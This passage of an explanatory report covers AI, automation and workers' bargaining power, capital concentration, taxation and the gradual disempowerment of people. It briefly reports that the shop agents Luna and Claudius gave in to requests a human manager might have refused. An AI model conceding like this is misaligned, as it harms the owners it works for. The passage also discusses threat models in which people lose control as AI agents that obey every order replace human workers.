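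Hyundai plans to start using Atlas, a humanoid robot made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics, at its plant in Georgia, US, in 2028. Atlas will first put parts in order for assembly, and the company expects it to assemble components by 2030, according to Carscoops' *Hyundai Settles With Striking Workers Worried Robots Will Take Their Jobs* (2026). Hyundai and its sister company Kia plan to use about 25,000 of the robots worldwide, according to Lee's *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US* (2026).

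Sources disagree about how much the strikes were about robots. Lee calls new technology one of the key issues that held up the deal. Hyundai said in July that the union's demands concerned pay and working conditions, according to *Hyundai заявила, что внедрение гуманоидных роботов не связано с бастующими рабочими* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an article on a Russian technology site. *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 타결…성과급 400%+1270만원* (최, 2026), which covers the final vote, lists disagreements over pay, bonuses, the retirement age and the reinstatement of dismissed workers, but not robots. Workers probably went on strike mostly over money, with robots giving them another reason to want security.

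The deal reflects this. Members got a raise of 100,000 won ($72) a month, large bonuses and 15 Hyundai shares each. On robots, they got information and the hiring of 500 workers, equal to about 1.3 percent of the union's membership. The new workers will join the company's production lines in South Korea, while the first robots go to Georgia. The union also accepted that robots and other new technology are essential to the company's competitiveness, according to *현대차·기아, 임단협 잠정합의…파업·진통 딛고 '맞손'* (홍, 2026). About 62 percent of those who voted approved the deal.

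### Bargaining with software

Most bargaining at work is informal. For example, a courier asks to finish early on Thursdays, or a cashier says she deserves more pay because she trained the last three recruits. Algorithmic management, which is already widespread, changes these conversations in three ways.

AI makes it cheaper for firms to monitor workers. Firms that can't see how hard people work often pay them more than they could earn elsewhere, so that they have something to lose if they are dismissed. If a worker values slacking off at $500 a year, and the firm has a 5 percent chance each year of catching and dismissing her, she will work properly only if losing the job would cost her at least $10,000. If software raises that chance to 50 percent, a loss of $1,000 is enough, and the firm can cut her pay without her working less. A good worker whose effort used to go unnoticed might gain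 from better records, but only if she can take them to another employer or her own firm fears losing her.

Software can also set pay separately for each worker. Suppose a delivery company needs three drivers, whose minimum rates are $18, $22 and $26 an hour. If it has to offer everyone the same rate, it must pay each driver $26, or $78 in total. If it can work out each driver's minimum from the jobs they have accepted and refused, it can pay $66 and keep the $12 that the first two drivers would have gained. The drivers may not know that they earn different rates, which makes it hard for them to demand equal pay.

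It is unclear how often companies do this. In 2025, Oxford University researchers analysed Uber drivers' trip records in Britain and found that after Uber introduced a new pricing algorithm, its typical share of a fare rose from about 25 to 29 percent and drivers' hourly income fell. This is consistent with the algorithm weakening drivers' position, but it doesn't show that Uber estimated what each driver would accept. A simple increase in commission would have had a similar effect.

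Finally, workers may have nobody to negotiate with. If software writes a courier's rota, the depot manager may have no power to change it, and the people who could are at headquarters and have never met her, so she can only follow the rota or leave.

AI agents could partly reverse this, because workers can talk to them. The shop agents Luna and Claudius both gave in to requests that a human manager might have refused, so workers might find AI managers easier to persuade than human ones. But owners lose money when an agent gives in too easily, so they have a reason to make it firmer. A firm that used copies of one agent as managers could make them all firmer at once.

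Software also separates workers from each other, and monitoring may discourage them from discussing a union. Some unions have responded by giving scattered workers a digital space where they can get advice, elect representatives and talk without their employer watching. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* describes this as a "digital clubhouse".

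### Ways to restore leverage

The weakest common remedy is a right to information. A 2021 Spanish law requires firms to tell employees' representatives about the rules and parameters of algorithms that affect working conditions, hiring or job retention. Drivers who learned that their company paid them different rates could use that information to demand a single rate. But information doesn't change what either side would get without a deal, so it helps most when workers already have some leverage. German works councils, which employees elect to represent them within a firm, have more power. An employer needs the council's agreement, or a ruling from a conciliation board, before introducing technology that can monitor staff.

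Limits on dismissal make replacing workers more expensive. In the example with the $30 machine, if dismissing the worker cost the firm $10 an hour over the machine's life, the firm would be willing to pay her up to $40 an hour, and her wage would rise from $25 to $30. She would benefit even if the firm had never intended to dismiss her.

Chinese tribunals have recently set limits of this kind. Chinese law lets an employer end a contract, with notice and severance pay, if a major change in "objective circumstances" makes it impossible to carry out. In December 2025, Beijing's labour authorities published the case of a man who had collected map data by hand until his company automated the work and dismissed him. The arbitrators ruled that adopting AI was the company's own business decision and didn't count as such a change, so the dismissal was unlawful. In a case published in 2026, a court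 in Hangzhou reached a similar conclusion about a man who checked the output of AI models for 25,000 yuan ($3,500) a month. His employer had automated much of the work and offered him another post at 15,000 yuan, then dismissed him when he refused.

These rulings don't bind other Chinese courts, though the authorities publish them as guidance. They also don't stop firms from automating. An employer can retrain people, move them to comparable jobs, negotiate a settlement or pay compensation for an unlawful dismissal. If a worker earns $40 an hour and a machine costs $15, replacing her saves about $50,000 a year, so the firm would recover even a full year's pay in compensation in about 19 months. The rulings don't help people whom the firm never hires, and strict limits on dismissal might make employers more reluctant to take on someone whose job AI could soon do.

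In sectoral bargaining, one agreement covers a whole industry. If only one of two packaging suppliers promises its union that it will keep its staff, the other can undercut it. An agreement that binds both removes this advantage. The Hollywood and dockworkers' contracts already work roughly like this, because each union negotiates with an association of employers. Such agreements are weaker when customers can buy from outside the industry or from abroad. For example, a studio that can't replace actors still competes with people who use AI to make videos at home.

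Workers who own part of the firm get back some of what they lose in wages. If being able to use a machine instead lets the firm cut pay from $40 to $25 an hour, profit rises by $15 an hour, and workers who own a fifth of the company get $3 back. They would keep receiving their share of the profits even if the firm no longer needed their labor, which no strike or contract can guarantee. But their holdings have to be large to make much difference. The 15 shares for each Hyundai union member add up to about 600,000 shares, or roughly 0.3 percent of the company's ordinary shares.

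Governments can also improve workers' outside options. Cheng and Schaal suggest that building safety nets now could give workers more bargaining power later. In the example with the $30 machine, a benefit that raised a worker's outside option from $10 to $20 an hour would raise her wage from $20 to $25. If the machine cost $15, the same benefit would end her job, because she would no longer accept the $12.50 an hour she would earn without the benefit. She would still be better off, with $20 an hour and her time to herself, as long as voters kept paying for the benefit.

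### Who pays for protecting jobs

Protecting jobs can make goods more expensive and hold back other workers. If a machine costs $15 an hour and a firm has to keep a worker at $40, customers or shareholders pay $25 an hour more than necessary. The worker could have produced $20 worth of something else in that time. Cheaper ports would benefit everyone who buys imported goods, including people much poorer than dockworkers. The average wage might rise too, though according to *Resolving the automation paradox*, pay could still fall in some sectors and inequality could grow.

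On this view, it would be better to automate the job and compensate the worker. The firm saves $25 an hour and she loses $20 by moving to her next best job, so the firm could cover her entire loss and still gain $5 an hour.

Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that automating a job can benefit a firm but hurt the economy. The firm compares the machine's cost with the worker's wage, but the economy gains only if the machine costs less than what she could produce elsewhere. If her wage is stuck at $40 an hour, she could earn only $20 elsewhere, and the machine costs $30, the firm saves $10 an hour by automating. She loses $20, so together they are $10 an hour worse off. Such losses may have been common. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that cost savings from automation raised US productivity by 3 percent between 1980 and 2016, but that replacing workers who earned high rents, meaning pay above what they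 could earn elsewhere, offset 60 to 90 percent of this gain. Their estimates depend on separating rents from pay for skill or unpleasant conditions, which is difficult.

The reply is weaker when AI is very cheap. If the machine costs $15 an hour and the worker could produce $20 an hour elsewhere, automating her job benefits the economy even though she loses from it. But if so many people lose their jobs that she could produce only $10 an hour elsewhere, keeping her in the job is better for the economy. A ban on automated cranes therefore costs the public most when the cranes are cheap and dockworkers could easily find other productive work.

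## Who receives income and holds control if wages shrink

If most income went to the owners of capital, people's living standards would depend on what they owned and on what governments taxed and paid out. People could also lose political influence, since governments and firms listen to them partly because they need their work. A government could pay everyone a generous income and still ignore what they wanted, so solving one problem wouldn't necessarily solve the other.

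### Who owns the capital

The richest 1 percent of US households own nearly a third of the country's wealth, and the poorest half own about 2.5 percent, according to the Federal Reserve. Trammell and Patel report in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42 percent owned no shares in 2022.

The kind of wealth people own also matters. Housing makes up about half of the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and ordinary houses aren't used to build or run AI. Land could become more valuable if robot factories and solar panels covered much of it, but that is probably a long way off. A few technology companies own much of the computing power, so most people can own it only through shares, and many AI start-ups don't sell shares to the public. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of US corporate capital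 rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent.

Suppose national income is $100,000 per household, and every household earns the average wage. The table excludes taxes, benefits and the cost of replacing worn-out machines.

| Household's capital | Income with a 60% labour share | Income with a 10% labour share | The same, if the economy is three times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $60,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 |
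| A tenth of the average | $64,000 | $19,000 | $57,000 |
| The average | $100,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Ten times the average | $460,000 | $910,000 | $2,730,000 |

A household without capital would need the economy to grow sixfold just to keep its old income.

### Would inequality keep growing?

Trammell and Patel argue that full automation would also make inequality grow from one generation to the next. In 2013, the economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth concentrates because rich people save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because when rich people built more machines, there weren't enough workers to use them all, so the return on machines fell and wages rose. If machines no longer needed workers, this would stop limiting inequality. After 50 years, a fortune that grows by 10 percent a year will be 2.5 times as large as one that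 started at the same size and grows by 8 percent.

Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and all capital earned the same return, income would be as unequal as wealth. Trammell and Patel suggest the income Gini could reach about 0.95, because shares are more concentrated than other wealth. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

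Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up, importing machines and know-how that make their workers more productive. Within countries, inheritance would matter more because nobody could work their way out of poverty.

The argument depends on machines replacing workers almost completely. It would fail if some essential work stayed human, or if customers kept spending much of their money on human services. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) separates this premise from Trammell and Patel's other claim, that a global progressive tax on capital would be "essentially the only way" to prevent extreme inequality. The premise could be true and this claim still false, because even with a labour share of zero, a government could use public ownership instead of the tax.

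Trammell and Patel also assume that today's owners would keep their property. Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Dos Capital* that economic debates about AI often rest on unstated assumptions, some of them absurd. This one is at least doubtful, since governments have confiscated property in much smaller upheavals.

### Could firms automate away their own customers?

Dismissed workers spend less, so firms that automate could end up with fewer customers. *The AI Layoff Trap*, by Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas, explains why firms might automate even if they all foresaw this loss of customers.

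Suppose ten firms share a market. Each worker earns $50,000, and an AI system can do the same job for $15,000, so a firm saves $35,000 by replacing a worker. The dismissed worker replaces 30 percent of her income through a new job or benefits, so she loses $35,000. She would have spent half of that on the industry's products, so each dismissal reduces the industry's sales by $17,500. The firm that dismissed her loses only a tenth of that, or $1,750, and its rivals lose the rest.

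Each further job is harder, and so more expensive, to automate than the last. A firm acting alone will keep automating until the next job would cost $33,250. If the ten firms wanted to maximise their joint profit, they would stop at $17,500. Acting separately, they therefore automate almost twice as many jobs as would be best for their own owners.

Mediocre AI can make every firm worse off. If the system costs $40,000 and is free to install, a firm gains $8,250 from each job it automates, but the ten firms together lose $7,500 per job. A monopolist wouldn't automate these jobs, because it would bear the whole loss of sales. Falk and Tsoukalas therefore expect the problem to be worst in industries with many competing firms.

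The most obvious objection to the basic model is that it assumes owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. If they spent half of the savings from automation on these products, the problem would disappear in the example with the $15,000 system. With the $40,000 system, they would have to spend 175 percent of the savings, which is impossible.

Owners seem to spend little of any extra income. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) calculates that an extra dollar of income from AI capital adds only about 1.6 cents to consumer spending, although this figure comes from illustrative inputs. But owners can invest, which the layoff model leaves out. The same paper reports that US investment in equipment rose by 17.2 percent in the first quarter of 2026, and that investment in data centres rose at an annual rate of more than 22 percent.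 Builders and chip makers earn that money and spend some of it.

Whether investment makes up for the lost consumer spending depends partly on central banks. In the model in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026), automation can cause a slump if policy doesn't respond, because income moves from workers, who spend all of it, to owners, who save much of it. Firms that expect weak sales then invest less too. If the central bank keeps interest rates low enough for full employment, the same automation causes an investment-led boom.

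This policy has limits. At first, real wages have to fall to keep everyone employed. Employers rarely cut nominal pay, so prices have to rise instead. Later, consumer demand may be so weak that even an interest rate of zero is too high. Fornaro and Wolf don't predict a slump, but because of these limits they suggest subsidising employment or cutting taxes on labour.

Public transfers can also replace lost spending. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, replacing all of a dismissed worker's income removes the problem. A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of work, raises sales but doesn't change what a firm gains from one more dismissal. Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on automation fully corrects firms' incentives. In the example, the tax would be $15,750 per job, the loss that each firm imposes on its rivals.

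The replies are convincing about total spending. A government and central bank that act quickly could probably prevent a collapse in demand. But even if building data centres kept total spending high, many people could still have very little income.

### What happens to tax revenue

Governments would have to pay for transfers just as their main source of revenue, taxes on labour, shrank. These taxes, including social contributions, raised 51.2 percent of EU tax revenue in 2023, according to the European Commission's *Data on Taxation Trends*. Consumption taxes raised 26.9 percent and capital taxes 21.9 percent. In the United States, payroll taxes provide 24.8 percent of federal, state and local revenue, according to the Tax Foundation, not counting income tax on wages.

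EU governments have recently come to rely more on taxing work. The European Commission's *Annual Report on Taxation 2026* finds that EU tax revenue rose to 39.4 percent of GDP in 2024, mainly because of labour taxes.

*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) estimates that EU countries tax labour income at 37.0 percent and capital income at 19.6 percent. Every €100 that moves from wages to profits therefore costs governments about €17. If the EU's labour share fell from its current 52 percent (by the paper's measure) to 10 percent at these rates, the two taxes would raise 21 percent of national income instead of 29 percent. The economy would have to grow by about a third for them to raise as much money as before.

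More modest automation can also strain government budgets. In the main scenario of Bastani and colleagues, automation makes the EU economy 12 percent larger. People would then want health care, education and other public services to grow by 11.3 percent, which would raise the deficit by nearly 1 percent of national income. Services could grow by 7.3 percent without raising the deficit, and freezing them at their current level would lower it by 1.5 percent. If foreigners supplied all the new capital, the deficit would grow even if services were frozen. The model leaves out any rise in unemployment, which would add to the cost.

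Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, propose relying mainly on consumption taxes as wages shrink. A consumption tax at a constant rate has the same effect as a tax on wages combined with a one-off tax on existing wealth. For example, a 25 percent tax on purchases is equivalent to a 20 percent tax on both. A consumption tax also reaches people who live off dividends, and it doesn't discourage saving, because the rate is the same whether people spend now or later.

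Such a tax can also redistribute income. Suppose average spending is $80,000 a year, and the government shares the revenue from a 25 percent tax equally, so that everyone receives $20,000. Someone who spends $40,000 pays $10,000 and comes out $10,000 ahead. Someone who spends $800,000 pays $200,000.

For the same reason, Korinek and Lockwood favour taxing AI services that people buy for themselves but not those that firms use in production. A "token tax" is a tax on the pieces of text that an AI model processes. Under their plan, a person chatting with an AI system would pay this tax, but a packaging firm using AI to design boxes would not. They would mostly keep taxes on robots or computing power for a later stage, because such taxes would discourage useful investment.

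In that later stage, AI systems would use a growing share of resources for purposes other than human consumption, so a consumption tax would not cover that use. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing such systems to harvesting, because taking too much slows the AI economy's growth and taking too little leaves people with no gain from it. In their simplest model, the best yearly tax on the AI systems' capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly estimated at about 4 percent. Korinek and Lockwood disclose that Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council and that Anthropic had no input into the paper.

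Other economists would tax AI earlier. In *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) find that governments should start once AI is good enough that office workers consider switching to manual jobs. That could happen well before full automation, since pay for cognitive work falls and pay for manual work rises in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues.

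### Why governments and firms might stop responding to people

Even if governments could raise enough money, they might not want to spend it on people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, and Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, make related arguments for this. Put together, they go roughly as follows:

1. Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and firms need them as workers and customers.
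2. This gives both a reason to keep people healthy, educated and fairly content, even where elections are weak or absent.
3. If AI does the work, governments can collect most of their revenue from a few AI companies, and firms can do without staff.
4. Educating people then brings in less revenue, and ignoring their protests costs less.
5. Whoever controls the AI can use the profits to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the change hard to reverse.

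Drago and Laine compare this to the "resource curse", in which governments funded by oil or minerals have less reason to invest in their citizens. The comparison makes the argument plausible but doesn't prove it. Political scientists still disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic, and Norway, which was already a stable democracy when it found oil, has stayed one.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control without anyone seizing power. Each firm or ministry could have sensible reasons to replace people with AI, and the effects would reinforce each other. For example, companies that earn more from AI can lobby for looser rules, which let them replace more people. Culture could change in the same way if people increasingly get their news, entertainment and company from AI systems.

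Handing decisions to AI adds to the problem, because people who carry out orders can also refuse them. The coup against the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 failed partly because commanders wouldn't storm the Russian parliament. An accountant who won't falsify the books restrains her employer in a smaller way. If AI agents did these jobs and obeyed every order, a leader would need the cooperation of far fewer people.

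Leaders could lose control as well, if competition with other firms or countries pushed them to approve AI recommendations they had no time to study.

### What might keep people in control

People can vote whether or not the economy needs their work. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. This is good evidence that people can keep political influence after they stop working. But pensioners live in countries that still rely mostly on human workers for taxes, policing and defence, so their experience doesn't show what would happen if hardly any workers were needed.

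Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive. They argue that redistribution should become easier because governments would no longer need to reward hard work. They also suggest that people can have power because they are able to cause damage, not only because they are needed, and that societies could find deliberate ways to keep power widely shared. They compare this to people going to the gym when their jobs no longer keep them fit. This seems right, but people would have to set up such arrangements while they still had the power to do so.

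Laws and courts also protect people who have no economic leverage, such as children. AI might make it cheaper to enforce the law and catch corrupt officials. But someone must be willing to enforce laws against the powerful, and the law protects billionaires' shares as strongly as it protects workers' pensions.

Shareholders can instruct a firm's AI and replace its directors. This keeps some people in control, but mainly those who own a lot of shares, and it gives no control to the 42 percent of Americans who own none.

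AI that faithfully served its users would solve more of the problem. If everyone had a loyal AI agent, people could use it to understand new laws, organise campaigns and notice when a company was cheating them. However, dictators and monopolists would have loyal agents too, and people who could afford more computing power would get more help. Power could therefore still become concentrated, even if no AI system pursued goals of its own.

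### What each response would solve

No single response deals with income, ownership and control together.

| Response | What it helps with | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Cash payments | Poverty and weak consumer spending | People depend on whoever controls the budget |
| Public investment fund | Gives the public a share of profits as wages fall | Concentrates ownership in the government |
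| Shares for each person | Spreads both income and ownership | Small stakes pay little, and people may sell them |
| Taxes on capital or computing power | Raises revenue and can limit large fortunes | Discourages investment or drives it abroad |
| Slower deployment | Gives workers and governments time to adapt | Delays cheaper goods, and work may move abroad |
| Required human decision-makers | Keeps people in place who can refuse orders | Provides little income, and approval can become a formality |

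How much capital the public would need to own depends heavily on how much the economy grows. In the earlier example, a household without capital earned $60,000 when the labour share was 60 percent. If the labour share fell to 10 percent and the economy tripled in size, a public fund that owned a ninth of all capital could pay every household the missing $30,000. If the economy didn't grow, the fund would have to own more than half.

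A government could buy the shares, or make companies pay a tax in shares instead of money, an idea that *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributes to Bearer-Friend and Polcz. Korinek and Lockwood see such stakes as insurance, because the fund's returns would probably rise if AI transformed the economy and revenue from wage taxes fell. If AI had less effect than expected, the fund would still earn ordinary returns. But a government that relied on an AI fund would be in much the same position as one that relies on oil revenue, so the fund could make the political problem worse unless citizens had a firm legal right to the payments.

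Giving shares directly to individuals avoids this. Under a 2025 law, the US government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. At a 6.5 percent annual return, that grows to about $3,100 by age 18, less than one month's pay on a $60,000 salary. A stake that could replace wages would have to be hundreds of times larger. People might also sell their shares and have no way to earn them back. Trammell and Patel suggest that governments might have to limit how fast people could spend their capital.

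Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has discussed a token tax, according to *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* (2026) by ITIF, a US think tank. OpenAI has suggested that governments may need higher taxes on capital gains and corporate income, levies on returns from AI, and incentives for firms to keep and retrain workers. ITIF accepts that governments may need a more durable source of revenue but opposes taxing the use of AI, arguing that this would discourage firms from adopting it.

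A more basic difficulty with taxing capital is that investors can go elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and the first raises its tax. If she earns 5 percent a year and invests all her earnings in the second country, she needs around a decade to have twice as much there as in the first. If fully automated factories earned 100 percent a year, she would need less than one year. Trammell and Patel therefore think that a capital tax would need international agreement, and that agreement would be harder to reach than today, because a country that attracted enough capital could outgrow the countries trying to punish it. They see more promise in taxing large inheritances, since people seem to save less for their heirs than for themselves.

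A tax on automation would slow deployment and could pay for retraining, but firms might move the work abroad. Falk and Tsoukalas suggest coordinating the tax between countries or charging it on imports, as some governments do with carbon. Slowing deployment helps only if governments use the time, for example to build a public fund while taxes on wages still bring in money.

Rules that require a human decision-maker make most sense for posts where a refusal matters most, such as those of soldiers, police officers, judges and senior officials. The people in these posts would also need the time, information and legal protection to refuse. Requiring a person to approve every order of cardboard would be expensive and would not protect anyone's political rights.
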